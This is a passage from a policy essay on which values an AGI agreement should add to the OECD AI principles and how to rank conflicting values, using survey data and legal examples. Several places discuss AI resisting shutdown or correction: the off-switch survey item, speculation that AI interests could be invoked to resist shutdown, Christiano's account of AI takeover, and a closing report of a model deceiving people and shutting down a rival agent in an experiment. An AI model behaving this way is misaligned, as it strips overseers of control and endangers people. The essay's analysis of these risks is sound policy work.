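| Accountability | A named organisation answers for everything a system does, including through its copies and the changes it makes to itself. Where harm could be irreversible, that organisation shows in advance that the system is safe. |

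No one can yet prove that a highly capable system will never resist correction, so a strict reading of the safety clause would keep AGI out of use until someone can. Drafters who do not want that result would have to specify how much evidence is enough.

### The other answers to Question 4

Under Question 4 in the Millennium Project's study, David Shapiro, an AGI alignment consultant, calls the values of GPAI and UNESCO generally good but objects that they assume people will always have full control of AI and that AI will remain a passive tool. He pointed out in 2023 that people were already building autonomous agents at home. He proposes principles that such agents would choose to adopt, which the science fiction author Karl Schroeder summarises as minimising suffering and maximising prosperity and understanding.

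Shapiro is right about the assumption, but human control can be a commitment as well as a prediction. A government can promise to keep people in charge because it doubts that they will stay in charge otherwise. His alternative is also hard to put into a treaty, since treaties bind states and an inspector would have trouble confirming that an AI had sincerely adopted any aim. His three aims can also conflict, since an experiment that increases understanding may cause suffering.

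The anonymous retired OECD expert who wanted to prioritize avoiding extinction said that a misaligned superintelligence would most threaten two values, human autonomy and human life. If people ever managed to build a safe superintelligence, it could help them decide on their other values. The short list is attractive, but this approach postpones questions such as who gets access to AGI, which governments will face well before a superintelligence can advise them.

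Some answers describe properties of a machine more than values for an agreement. Stephen Wolfram wanted AGI to have a measure of truth, and Judea Pearl wanted it to reason about cause and effect. Del Ser thought the AI Act's list, which includes human oversight, privacy and fairness, was a very complete starting point. The anonymous member of the Russian Academy of Science complained that there were already too many regulatory initiatives.

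Two of the respondents saw little point in such lists. Peter Voss, who runs the AI company Aigo.ai, called them "feel-good activities". Ben Goertzel argued that writing down principles is not the hard part, because ChatGPT can already give the answer an ethical person would give. In his view, the companies and governments in charge of AI would rather have it serve their own ends, and publishing a list does not change that.

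This criticism has some support, since governments told the OECD that their main difficulty was turning such broad principles into practical measures. But the EU's AI Act and the Framework Convention both use the OECD's definition of an AI system, and Korea, Italy, Lithuania and Türkiye drew on the principles for their national strategies. This is evidence that the principles influence laws and policies, but weaker evidence that they affect how developers behave. Goertzel's own diagnosis also supports having rules. If the danger lies with the people who control AI, a chatbot's good answers do not help, whereas other governments could use a written standard to hold those people to account. His argument does count against unenforced lists of principles, which include most of the existing ones.

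### The override clause of 2024

A year after Russell and Shapiro gave their answers, the OECD's members changed the text in a way that is relevant to both. Under the safety principle as revised in May 2024, mechanisms should be in place, "as appropriate", so that people can override, repair or safely decommission AI systems that risk causing undue harm or show "undesired behaviour". The OECD's review explains the change by referring to discussions about humans losing control of AI, a key topic at the British government's AI safety summit in November 2023.

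So the principles no longer treat AI purely as a passive tool. But the OECD's background note describes the override as happening "by human interaction", and the principle itself omits those words, so a developer could arguably comply by having one AI supervise another. It is also unclear who decides what counts as "undesired", as it is with "function appropriately". An authoritarian government might well consider a model's refusal to identify dissidents undesired.

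The clause also fits poorly with how the OECD describes its principles. *Evolving with innovation*, an OECD article about the revision with a disclaimer that it gives only its authors' opinions, explains that the principles address tangible risks such as cyberattacks, misuse and privacy violations, while the OECD handles hypothetical scenarios in other ways, such as horizon scanning. This is meant to keep the principles practical, which is reasonable for a text that 47 jurisdictions have endorsed and have to apply to the systems they already have. But loss of control was presumably one of the hypothetical scenarios, and it entered the principles within six months of the summit. As AI improves, other hypothetical risks will become tangible, and somebody will have to keep updating the text to cover them.

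### How a revision works and what it cannot do

The OECD's Digital Policy Committee, through its working party on AI, reviews the principles and reports to the OECD Council, which adopts any changes. This can be quick: the Council adopted the new definition of an AI system 23 days after the committee approved it on 16 October 2023. The broader revision took about five months from the questionnaire that the committee's staff sent to governments in December 2023. The next report is due by May 2029, within five years of the revision, and later ones at least every ten years. Nothing in the OECD's text prevents an earlier revision, but the timetable alone would be far too slow for AGI.

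In their replies to the questionnaire, some governments suggested that the OECD assess whether the principles suit the most advanced models. One thought more work might be needed to establish whether the principles are effective against the risks of these models, and several wanted regulation as well. The sample was small, since only seven governments answered the question about the top risks.

Even an excellent revision would remain a recommendation, so it could not oblige the hospital group's government to admit inspectors, or stop a training run. The OECD can also adopt a Decision, which binds every member except those that abstain and may include monitoring. Its members could in theory adopt rules on AGI that way, but the rules would not bind China, which is not a member. More realistically, a revision could supply wording for a later treaty, just as the drafters of the Framework Convention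 borrowed the OECD's definition.

### GPAI's agenda and the OECD's work on AGI

GPAI's ministers and officials met in New Delhi in February 2026. Their statement describes GPAI's mission as "grounded in the OECD AI Principles" (GPAI, 2026). The main projects it lists include data on computing power and investment, a policy toolkit for governments, AI in agriculture and the analysis of new developments, "including agentic AI". The statement does not mention AGI.

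Agentic AI systems pursue goals over many steps with little supervision. *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations*, an OECD working paper from the same month, compares existing definitions of agentic AI and maps their common features onto the OECD's definition of an AI system. The paper covers part of the problem, since AGI would also act on its own. But an agent that books flights is autonomous without being better than its user at much else. The principles are weakest on oversight and explanation, which fail mainly when a system surpasses the people who are supposed to check it.

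The OECD has worked on AGI outside the principles, mostly by trying to measure and anticipate it. Its *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* offers a set of indicators as a "principled and cautious" way to track progress towards AGI. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), which had input from nine GPAI delegations, uses these indicators to describe four possible futures, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. AGI and superintelligence are variants of the last. The paper treats all four as plausible and gives no probabilities. Its evidence stops in October 2025, and the first future, in which capabilities plateau at roughly the level of that date, is already out of date.

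Hobbs and colleagues give one possible definition of AGI as a system that reaches human level, a score of 5, on all nine indicators, two of which concern physical manipulation and robots. A system could surpass people at all kinds of thinking and still not qualify as AGI because it handles objects clumsily. If a revised principle applied only to AGI in this sense, it might take effect after the system had become more capable than the people overseeing it.

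The OECD publication most relevant to values is probably the foresight report *Assessing potential future artificial intelligence risks, benefits and policy imperatives*. It includes the concentration of power among ten priority risks and "red lines" for AI among ten policy priorities, neither of which appears in the principles.

### What the Millennium Project's survey found

The second phase of the Millennium Project's study tested some possible additions on a wider group using a Real-Time Delphi, an online survey in which participants can read each other's comments and change their answers until it closes. The project recruited people through its branches around the world and through an open invitation, *AGI global governance Real-Time Delphi* (2023), to anyone studying or working on the subject. The project counts 335 participants from 65 countries, though its detailed report records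 338 people signing in and 229 answering at least one question. Of those who gave their gender, 76 percent were men.

Participants rated 41 possible requirements for AGI outside the military. These are some of the ones that bear on values, with the share of respondents who gave them 9 or 10 out of 10, according to the Millennium Project:

| Requirement | Rated 9 or 10 |
|---|---|
| An AGI cannot disable its human-controlled off-switch or prevent human intervention | 75% |
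| An AGI must identify itself as AI | 74% |
| No subliminal or psychological manipulation of people | 68% |
| Developers prove safety before they get a licence | 57% |
| An AGI reinforces human development and does not treat people as commodities | 51% |
| Proof of alignment with agreed international principles, such as the OECD's | 50% |
| Auditors check training material for bias and for shared human values | 49% |
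| An AGI can distinguish how people act from how they should act | 45% |
| An AGI has a rich capacity for self-reflection and compassion | 29% |

Limits on what an AGI may do mostly ranked higher than attempts to give it good values. Compassion, which Goertzel had put first in his answer on the hierarchy, ranked near the bottom. The comments suggest that one reason was the difficulty of verifying values. One participant asked what could prove alignment when people cannot establish it even among themselves. Another thought compassion depended too much on culture and wanted something measurable instead.

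Participants could give every item a 10, so the ratings do not show how they would rank the values. The participants were also largely self-selected, and the organisers wrote the items, some of which combine several ideas. The only item that contains an ordering is respect for the three laws of robotics from Isaac Asimov's fiction, which 60 percent of participants gave top marks. Under these laws, a robot must not harm people, must obey them unless that would cause harm, and may protect itself only if neither of the other laws forbids it. The survey cannot show whether participants supported the order or just the laws.

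### What to add

Human control is the strongest candidate to add to the principles. The override clause already partly covers it, the highest-rated item in the survey is about it, and it has support beyond the OECD. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a report led from Beijing and Cambridge, notes that China has proposed guidelines to address the loss of control over AI. However, survey participants warned that switching off an AGI could itself do damage and that an attacker might exploit the off switch.

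Goertzel's complaint raises a deeper difficulty, since control by people always means control by particular people. An AGI that obeys its owner perfectly could make that owner very powerful. A principle of human control therefore needs to be accompanied by limits on concentrated power, which the OECD's text does not clearly provide. Its growth principle aims to reduce inequality, but that mostly concerns who benefits. Respect for democratic values would count against a government that used AGI to stay in office, but it protects less clearly against a company too powerful to regulate. None of the survey's 41 requirements limits the power anyone may gain from AGI.

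Two of the governance models that participants rated offer very different remedies. Forty-five percent thought it would be effective to have AGI emerge from many developers, with no single owner, and 42 percent said the same of putting the most powerful chips in a few internationally supervised centres with equal access for treaty members. The first would spread power but make control much harder. The second would make control easier, as long as power did not become concentrated in the supervisors instead. A principle could leave this choice open and forbid anyone to use AGI to escape the law, the courts or elections.

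The safety principle arguably covers preventing catastrophe already, since a serious risk of mass death is unreasonable on any reading. Preventing catastrophe still deserves a separate entry, whatever its rank, because governments have mostly applied the safety principle to ordinary products and because accountability comes too late for irreversible harm. One survey participant thought "safety" too vague and suggested starting with red lines, such as self-replication and advising terrorists on how to design bioweapons. Red lines are easier to check than a general duty, but they would miss dangers that nobody has listed. They would also need to cover military systems, which the survey left out.

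Verifiability differs from the other values because nobody wants it for its own sake. Under the OECD's accountability principle, developers should keep records that allow analysis and answers to inquiries, but outsiders get no right to see them. Support in the survey fell as the checks became more intrusive. Fifty-seven percent gave the highest rating to proof of safety before licensing, 47 percent to unannounced inspections and 40 percent to random access to an AGI's code by a UN agency. Some participants doubted that anyone could audit trillions of words of training data or that companies would reveal it. In the hospital dispute, listing verifiability as a value would give the inspectors an extra argument against the patients' privacy, even if the diagnostic model endangered no one. It would be better to write it as a duty to provide evidence for each other commitment, so that the strength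 of the inspectors' claim depends on what they are checking.

The most speculative extension would cover the interests of AI systems themselves. The OECD's principles call for good outcomes for "people and the planet", but not for AI. Under Question 4, the podcaster Lex Fridman raised the prospect of AGIs that do not want to die and compared the politics to those of abortion. A survey participant thought people should consider the will of an AGI if it turned out to be self-aware. If such systems did have interests, the override clause could harm them, and a duty to respect those interests would conflict directly with human control. There is no agreed test for whether an AI system has interests, and a company might claim that its product does in order to resist a shutdown. For now, an agreement probably could not usefully go beyond a commitment to review the question at fixed intervals. Gabriel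 Mukobi, then a doctoral student at Stanford, gave a good reason for such reviews in his answer to Question 4. He said that people share many values, but that these should not be frozen in time, because societies once agreed that women should not vote.

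## Choosing a rule of ordering

Even if a revised set of principles named every value that AGI calls for, a treaty body could still be unable to decide what to do when two of them conflict. The drafters of the principles therefore also need a rule of ordering. The four main candidates are strict rank, floors, weights and the proportionality test, and they can lead to different decisions on the same facts.

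Suppose a treaty body has to choose rules for training the most advanced AI models. Option A sets no limits. Option B requires developers to get a licence and admit inspectors, and gives countries that accept inspection access to the licensed models. Option C halts all such training. The body's staff estimate the risk of catastrophe under each option and score each one out of 100 for human rights and for fairness between states. The figures are imaginary.

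| Option | Risk of catastrophe | Human rights | Fairness between states |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: no limits | 2% | 70 | 40 |
| B: licensing and inspection | 0.5% | 60 | 70 |
| C: a halt | 0.1% | 45 | 30 |

C scores low on rights because enforcing a halt takes a lot of surveillance, and low on fairness because it preserves the lead of countries that already have good models. The rights scores exclude the effect a catastrophe would have on people's rights, since the risk column covers that.

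### Strict rank

Under a strict rank, the body compares the options on the highest value first and looks at the next value only to break a tie. The philosopher John Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, calls this a lexical order, because a dictionary orders words the same way, using the second letter only for words that share the first. His theory puts equal liberty ahead of the principle that governs economic and social inequalities.

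The body must choose C if safety comes first, A if human rights come first, and B if fairness comes first, so it cannot apply the rule until somebody has fixed the order. After that, the rule requires very little of the body. The staff need to know which option is safest, but not by how much, and nobody has to compare safety with rights. Rawls found the rule attractive because it avoids balancing altogether.

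A strict ranking sacrifices any amount of a lower-ranked value for a tiny gain in a higher-ranked one. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025), a paper on giving AI systems strictly ranked objectives, explicitly states the assumption that an infinitesimal gain on the first objective is worth more than a large gain on the second. In the example, C's risk is 0.4 percentage points lower than B's, but C scores 15 points lower on rights and 40 points lower on fairness. A strict ranking would still choose C if the difference in risk were a millionth of a percentage point and C's rights score were zero. The hospital group would have to hand over every patient file if reading them lowered the risk of catastrophe at all.

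The body might try to soften the rule by treating small differences in risk as ties and breaking them by rights score. If a gap of up to half a percentage point counts as a tie, B now beats C. But suppose there is also an option D, a lighter licensing scheme with a risk of 0.9 percent and a rights score of 65. D's risk is within half a point of B's and its rights score is higher, so D beats B. C is 0.8 points safer than D, too large a gap to count as a tie, so C beats D. The body therefore prefers B to C, D to B and C to D, and its decision will depend on the order in which it considers the proposals.

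Rawls did not think a strict, or lexical, ranking could be exactly right in general, but he thought it could work as an approximation if the higher principles set definite requirements that people can fulfil. A society can secure equal liberty, for example, and then turn to the next principle. If the top principle is to maximise something, nobody can ever finish satisfying it, so the lower principles never come into play. "Minimise the risk of catastrophe" has this defect, because there is nearly always a way to reduce the risk further. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) proposes giving obedience to a shutdown instruction lexical priority over whatever task an AI is helping with. This rule avoids the defect because the AI can comply completely, and can get on with the task until somebody gives the instruction.

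The Delaney Clause of 1958 put a strict ranking into American food law. Regulators may not approve a food additive that causes cancer in people or animals, however small the dose or large the benefit. The clause also came to cover many pesticide residues. The National Research Council's *Regulating Pesticides in Food* (1987) compared several policies for 28 pesticides that regulators suspected of causing tumours. A zero-risk rule for all food would have eliminated the whole estimated cancer risk from these residues and revoked every permit for them. A ceiling of one in a million for each pesticide on each crop would have eliminated 98 percent of the risk and revoked 32 percent of the permits. Removing the last 2 percent of the risk would have meant revoking the other 68 percent of the permits. The Council's committee warned that all these estimates were very uncertain and that readers should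 look at the general pattern.

The clause could even make food more dangerous. Regulators rejected new pesticides that carried a slight cancer risk, while older and probably riskier ones stayed on the market because the law made them hard to cancel, as James Wilson explains in Resources' *Resolving the Delaney Paradox*. In 1988 the Environmental Protection Agency tried to make an exception for negligible risks, refusing to revoke its approval of four pesticides after evidence emerged that they caused cancer. A federal appeals court ruled in 1992 that this violated the clause, according to ELR's *Les v. Reilly*. Congress moved pesticide residues to a standard of "reasonable certainty of no harm" in 1996, but the clause still applies to other food additives, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pesticide Legislation*. The parties to a treaty would probably find it harder than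 a single legislature to correct a ranking they regretted.

### Floors

A floor is a minimum level of a value that nobody may trade away. For a risk, the floor is a ceiling on how high the risk may be. If the treaty sets a ceiling of 1 percent and then lets human rights decide, A is ruled out, B and C both pass, and the body chooses B because it does better on human rights. C's extra safety does not affect the choice because both options are already under the ceiling. A floor therefore avoids the waste of a strict ranking, which would sacrifice human rights for that extra safety.

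To apply the ceiling, the body has to estimate the risk of each option, not just compare the options. It also needs another rule for choosing among the options that pass, and a provision for cases where none do. Adding a second threshold can rule out every option. If the treaty also required a rights score of at least 65, for example, none of the three options would satisfy both conditions.

The choice then depends on where the ceiling is set. At 2 percent or more, A passes and is chosen because it does best on rights. From 0.5 percent up to 2, B is chosen. From 0.1 percent up to 0.5, only C passes, and below 0.1 percent nothing does. Governments that disagree about how much safety matters would argue about the ceiling instead, and they would want a reason to set it at 1 percent rather than 0.3.

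Stuart Russell, who wanted developers to prove their systems safe, has asked governments to set acceptable levels of risk for each type of consequence, according to NDTV's *Chernobyl-Scale Disaster Warning In AI Pioneer Stuart Russell's Note To World*. In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025), he argues for a specific figure by comparison with nuclear power. If an acceptable chance of a meltdown is one in ten million a year, an acceptable chance of extinction must be between one in 100 million and one in a billion. But if the risks in the example are also yearly, even the halt exceeds the laxer of Russell's limits by a factor of 100,000, and the body would have no policy it could choose. Unless the treaty has a fallback, a ceiling that no available policy can meet works like a strict rank.

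Measuring the risk may be harder than choosing the number. The same article gives estimates of catastrophic harm of 25 percent from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and 10 percent from Sundar Pichai, the head of Google. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that some researchers' estimates are well above 20 percent. These are informed opinions that no inspector could check. Nuclear engineers have a better method, which is to break an accident down into failures of particular parts, estimate the probability of each and combine them. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces this method to a large 1975 study of reactor safety and explains that it works when engineers can specify the ways a system might fail, which nobody can do for general-purpose AI. The paper drew on a workshop of 22 experts and found no consensus on what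 the state of the art in AI risk modelling is. Staff might therefore be unable to tell the treaty body honestly whether the risk under B is 0.5 percent or 1.5 percent.

Developers mostly get around this by using capability thresholds, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026). When a model can do a specified dangerous thing, the developer has to add safeguards. Inspectors can test a capability more easily than a probability, but somebody still has to judge how much risk the capability carries. Many organisations also measure marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds to a baseline, but their baselines differ. A treaty that copied this approach could let the total risk climb indefinitely, as long as each new model was only slightly riskier than the last. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises one developer for promising to avoid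 "severe harm" without defining it, and recommends that the company state the maximum risk it will accept, ideally as a probability and a severity.

American legislators faced a similar problem in their 1996 pesticide law. They put no general figure for a safe residue in the law. For harms with a known safe dose, a committee told regulators in its report to expect a hundredfold margin below the level at which animals showed no effect. The law also contains an exception for harms such as cancer that may have no safe dose. Regulators may let an existing residue limit stay above the safe level if the pesticide prevents a greater health risk or a serious disruption of the food supply. Even then, the yearly risk may be no more than ten times the safe level, and the lifetime risk no more than twice, according to the Congressional Research Service. A floor can therefore allow exceptions while still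 limiting them. Wilson predicted in 1996 that companies would seldom use the exception, partly because it required finer measurements than the usual data allowed.

### Weights

Weights give each value a share in a total score, so a high score on one value can make up for a low score on another. The body first has to score every value on the same scale. Suppose it scores safety as 100 minus 40 points for each percentage point of risk, which gives A 20 points, B 80 and C 96. It then multiplies each score by its weight and adds up the results. With weights of 0.5 for safety, 0.3 for rights and 0.2 for fairness, B's total is 0.5 × 80 + 0.3 × 60 + 0.2 × 70 = 72.

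| Option | Safety score | Total with weights 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | Total with weights 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 39 | 27 |
| B | 80 | 72 | 77 |
| C | 96 | 67.5 | 84.3 |

B wins with the more even weights, and C wins with the weights that favour safety. Unlike a strict rank, the method considers how much each option gains and loses. It also avoids the threshold that a floor creates, where a small change in risk can decide the case.

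A weighted sum also hides political choices in its arithmetic. Everyone would notice a change in the weights, but fewer people would question the 40 points subtracted for each percent of risk. If the staff subtract 10 points instead, the safety scores become 80, 95 and 99. With weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, B then gets 89 and C gets 86.7, so the decision changes although the weights and the facts are the same. A delegation that had negotiated a safety weight of 0.8 could lose the result it wanted because of a number set in a technical annex.

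The weights also imply trade-offs between safety and rights that the formula doesn't state and that governments would hardly defend in public. With the safety score as first defined and weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, lowering the risk by less than a third of a percentage point would justify cutting the rights score from 100 to zero. With the more even weights, lowering the risk by a full percentage point would justify a loss of about 67 points of rights.

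Rawls treats the choice of weights as an essential part of any view of justice. Two people can accept the same principles, weigh them differently and end up with what he calls "profoundly opposed political convictions". He also describes weights that change with the situation: the less equal a society is, the more extra well-being most people would want in return for a further loss of equality. Fixed weights cannot reflect this. In the example, a drop from 45 points of rights to 35 counts as much as a drop from 95 to 85, even if secret detention begins in the lower range.

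Still, publishing weights is more honest than using them silently, as a body that decides by discretion may well do. Critics can recalculate the totals with other figures to see whether the result holds. With the more even weights, B beats both alternatives whether the staff use 40 or 10, which is some reason to trust that result.

### The proportionality test

Courts and human rights bodies use the proportionality test to decide whether a government may limit a right. The measure must have a legitimate aim, be suitable for achieving it and be necessary, and its harm must not outweigh its benefit. The UN Human Rights Committee's *General Comment No. 27* (1999), on freedom of movement, explains necessity as a duty to choose the least intrusive measure that might achieve the result. The test therefore puts the burden of justification on whoever wants to limit the right, rather than ranking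 all the options.

Suppose the treaty's aim is to keep the risk of catastrophe below 1 percent. B and C achieve this and A does not, but B leaves the rights score at 60 while C reduces it to 45. C therefore fails the test of necessity, because B also works and is less intrusive. The body never considers whether C's additional safety is worth the loss of rights. If the aim were instead to make the risk as low as possible, B would not achieve it and C would pass the test, so whoever words the aim can determine the outcome before the body hears the case.

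B still has to pass the last step, the balancing of costs and gains. The German legal philosopher Robert Alexy (2003), in *On Balancing and Subsumption*, sets out a formula for this step:

Concrete weight of the right = (I₁ × W₁ × R₁) ÷ (I₂ × W₂ × R₂)

The figures above the line concern the right that the measure would limit, and those below it concern the competing value. I₁ is how seriously the measure would interfere with the right, and I₂ is how seriously forgoing the measure would harm the competing value. Each is 1 for light, 2 for moderate or 4 for serious. W₁ and W₂ are the importance of the right and of the competing value apart from the specific case, and they cancel out if they are equal. R₁ and R₂ are the reliability of the evidence for each side. Each is 1 if the evidence is certain, ½ if it is plausible and ¼ if it is merely not evidently false. If the result is above 1, the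 right takes priority. If it is below 1, the competing value does, and if it is exactly 1, neither does.

Alexy applies the formula to a ruling in which Germany's Federal Constitutional Court upheld the ban on cannabis. The ban certainly interfered with liberty, so R₁ is 1. The court found the evidence that the ban was needed to protect public health only plausible, so R₂ is ½. Even if the harm to health without a ban would be serious, the lower half of the formula comes to 4 × ½ = 2. A moderate interference with liberty gives (2 × 1) ÷ (4 × ½) = 1, a stalemate, which leaves the choice to the legislature. A serious interference would give 2, and the ban would be unconstitutional. Since the court upheld the ban, Alexy concludes that it must have considered the interference moderate at most, an assumption the judges had not stated. The formula helps to find such assumptions, but it can't show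 that imprisoning people for cannabis is only a moderate interference.

For option B, a treaty body might call the interference with rights light and certain, and the threatened catastrophe serious. If the evidence of catastrophe is plausible, the result is 1 ÷ (4 × ½) = ½, and licensing is justified. If the evidence is merely not evidently false, the result is 1, a stalemate. The outcome would therefore depend on the body's view of a disputed scientific question. The scale also stops at 4, so human extinction counts for no more than serious damage to public health. Alexy offers a finer scale of nine steps, from 1 to 256, and accepts that some values, such as life, have a greater abstract weight. A body could use either device to give extinction more weight, but it would then have to agree on numbers, as it would with weights.

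The typical weakness of proportionality is that it gives the decision to whoever applies the test. Of the nine pairings of light, moderate and serious, three are stalemates. In the other six, the outcome follows from labels the judge chose. Peixoto, in *Robert Alexy's balancing*, lists several powers that judges gain this way, including the power to find the principles to be balanced and decide how important each one is. Jürgen Habermas went further, arguing that there are no rational standards for such weighing, so judges do it arbitrarily or by habit. Another German critic, Ernst-Wolfgang Böckenförde, objected that the test takes decisions away from parliaments, according to *Limited Review in Balancing Fundamental Rights*.

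Alexy replies to Habermas that judges have to give reasons for their labels, and that other people can understand and dispute those reasons. This is a good answer for a constitutional court with decades of published judgments, but a weaker one for a new technical body that meets in private. The Human Rights Committee adds two safeguards that a treaty could borrow. Laws that restrict a right should use precise criteria and give officials no "unfettered discretion", and no restriction may impair the essence of the right, which sets a minimum level of protection within the test. The draft treaty on superintelligence lacks precise criteria for disputes such as the hospital's.

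### Values without a common scale

Some philosophers deny that anyone can measure values such as safety and rights on one scale. Ruth Chang's *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)* (2013) describes incommensurable items as ones that "lack a common measure". In the best-known example, from Joseph Raz, someone could have a successful career as either a lawyer or a clarinettist, and neither career seems better. If the two were exactly equal, a slightly higher salary for the lawyer would make law the better career, but it doesn't seem to. So the careers don't seem to be equal either.

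The same argument works for B and C. Someone may be unable to say whether the lower risk under C makes up for its disadvantages. If B and C were equally good, raising C's rights score from 45 to 46 would make C better, but few undecided people would find that increase decisive. A weighted total cannot represent this reaction, because two totals must either be equal or differ, and the option with the higher total counts as better.

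The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* surveys several replies. One is that one option is better, but people don't know enough to tell which. John Broome thinks "better than" is vague. Like "bald", it has borderline cases, so it may be indeterminate which career is better. Chang accepts that neither option is better and that they are not equal, but argues that they can still be comparable, a relation she calls being "on a par". In her example, neither Mozart nor Michelangelo was more creative than the other, and it would be odd to call them equally creative, but both were plainly more creative than a bad sculptor. She argues that if Mozart is comparable with the bad sculptor, he should remain comparable with each slightly better sculptor in a series leading up to Michelangelo.

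Alexy replies that judges can compare how much a magazine article and a sum of money each matter under the constitution, without having to compare the two directly. For this they need only a shared point of view and a rough scale. He illustrates this with a satirical magazine that called a paraplegic army officer a "born Murderer" and, in a later issue, a "cripple". The Federal Constitutional Court considered an award of damages a serious interference with free expression. It found the first insult moderate at most, because the magazine had given many people similar joke descriptions, and the second serious, because it humiliated a disabled man. It therefore allowed damages only for the second. The court's reasoning is hardly arbitrary, though people may disagree with it about the first insult.

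This shows that judges can rank interferences by seriousness, but not that they can multiply and divide them. *How to Compare the Length of Lines to the Weight of Stones* objects that Alexy's arithmetic requires a ratio scale, on which one good can be twice as valuable as another, and doubts that constitutional values have one. Alexy himself presents the numbers as an illustration of how judges reason. His method also relies on a shared point of view, which is a bigger problem for a treaty. German judges all interpret one constitution, whereas the parties to the Framework Convention, for example, have accepted different human rights treaties. An AGI treaty would have to supply the common viewpoint itself by specifying what its body should regard as a light or a serious loss.

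The most practical reply is that choices get made anyway. If the treaty body declares B and C incommensurable and adjourns, the world gets option A, which may be worse than either. Amartya Sen argues that a choice can be justified if no other option is better, even when the chosen one is not the best. On this view the body may choose either B or C, provided that neither is worse than the other or than A. This is a sound answer to the claim that incommensurability makes an ordering impossible. However, people can choose without measuring anything, so the argument doesn't justify assigning values weights to two decimal places.

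A body that chooses freely between such options can also go wrong over time. It might pick C over B this year, replace C with a slightly worse version of B next year because that too seems neither better nor worse than C, and then move to a slightly worse version of C. Each step would look justified, but the body would end up with a worse policy than it started with. Broome's solution is to stick to the earlier choice or openly repudiate it. For a treaty body, this would mean publishing its reasons and following its precedents unless it explained why it had changed its mind.

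Incommensurability affects some rules more than others. Weighting requires a common scale from the start. Proportionality requires at least a rough one at the last step, but the necessity test compares measures only by whether they achieve the aim and how much they intrude on the right, so C fails it without anyone having to measure safety in units of rights. Floors and strict ranks also compare options on one value at a time. Setting a floor does require considering other values, but negotiators can do that once and in public.

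Incommensurability does not imply a strict ranking, though. Raz imagines someone being offered money to leave their spouse for a month. Most people find such an offer insulting, and he thinks that refusing to put a price on companionship is part of what it means to have it. But he denies that companionship is therefore worth more than any amount of money. Similarly, a government may refuse to put a price on human rights without believing that the smallest right should take priority over every other consideration.

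### When mistakes are permanent

Weights and proportionality work well when a decision is easy to reverse. A treaty body could share out computing time among countries by a weighted formula, publish the results and correct the weights a year later. Proportionality suits disputes such as the one over the patient files, where inspectors can start with limited access and ask for more if they need it. In both cases the body learns from its errors, and the people who lost out may still get a remedy. A floor is useful here mainly to protect individuals from a run of small losses that each look reasonable. A strict rank is usually wasteful, though it can help officials who have no time to weigh the values.

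Nobody could learn from an error that caused human extinction. Weights are also least suitable for this risk, because they let gains elsewhere offset a risk of extinction, which nobody could undo. A ceiling on the risk prevents that trade, even if its level is somewhat arbitrary. Because the estimates are so uncertain, a cautious treaty could also require the pessimistic estimate to be under the ceiling. If the estimates for B ranged from 0.2 to 1.5 percent, B would then fail a ceiling of 1 percent until its supporters produced better evidence.

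The treaties against chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines are a precedent for going further. As Jackson and colleagues note, they treat some risks as intolerable and forbid their source. These bans also meet Rawls's condition for a strict rank, because a state can satisfy them completely, for example by getting rid of all its landmines. An AGI treaty could likewise ban a specific act, such as deploying a system that resists shutdown. Giving strict priority to reducing risk in general would not be sensible, because the body would have to keep sacrificing everything else even to reduce the risk from 0.1 percent to 0.09 percent.

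Human rights violations can be as irreversible as catastrophes, though which of the two should rank first is a separate question. Governments can lift a halt if it proves unnecessary, which is a reason to prefer C to B when the estimates are poor, but they may be slower to dismantle the surveillance that enforced it. A patient whose medical records leak cannot make them private again, and nobody can compensate a person who has died in detention. If drafters reserve floors for irreversible harms, they will need floors for some human rights too.

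## Whether preventing catastrophe should come first

Floors for several irreversible harms can conflict with each other, so drafters may still have to decide which harm matters most. The retired OECD expert in the Millennium Project's study thought that avoiding human extinction should override everything else. The argument for that view has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Human extinction, or a permanent loss of human control, would end every other value that an agreement protects.
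2. Advanced AI carries a real chance of causing one or the other.
3. An international agreement can lower that chance.
4. Preventing such a catastrophe should therefore rank first.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the general case for putting prevention first in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). He defined existential risks as those that threaten to wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth, or to permanently and drastically destroy its potential. If Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, each living for about a century, there will be 10^16 future lives. Lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would then save 100 million lives in expectation, more than almost any other policy could.

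This calculation gives people who do not exist yet the same weight as people who do, which many governments would not accept. But even if they count only the more than eight billion people alive now, a 1 percent chance of extinction amounts to over 80 million expected deaths. Bostrom offered "maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe" as a rule of thumb, not a strict ranking, and acknowledged that there are other moral ends.

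### Whether survival comes before everything else

The premise that catastrophe would end every other value is clearly true of extinction, since nobody would be left to have rights or a fair share of anything, but less clearly true of a loss of control. Paul Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, describes an AI takeover as a situation in which AI systems decide what happens on Earth, much as humans do today, and nobody can stop them. Christiano, who used to be head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die. Even survivors would have lost the power to govern themselves. But some other values could survive, since the AI systems might keep people healthy and treat them equally, though they could stop doing so at any time.

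Survival is necessary for every other good, which makes preventing extinction extremely valuable. But ranking it strictly first also requires every small increase in the chance of survival to be worth more than any amount of those other goods, and that doesn't follow. People have to be alive to enjoy a friendship, yet they accept a small risk of a fatal crash to drive across town and see their friends.

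### How large the risk is

Much of the public evidence from 2026 is about Anthropic's models. In August the company raised its rating of the risk from misalignment (AI acting against its developers' intentions) from "very low" to "low", according to ITmedia's Japanese article *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」* (roughly "Mythos 5 stops at nothing, deceives people, eliminates rivals"). In one controlled experiment, the company's Mythos 5 model shut down a competing AI agent.

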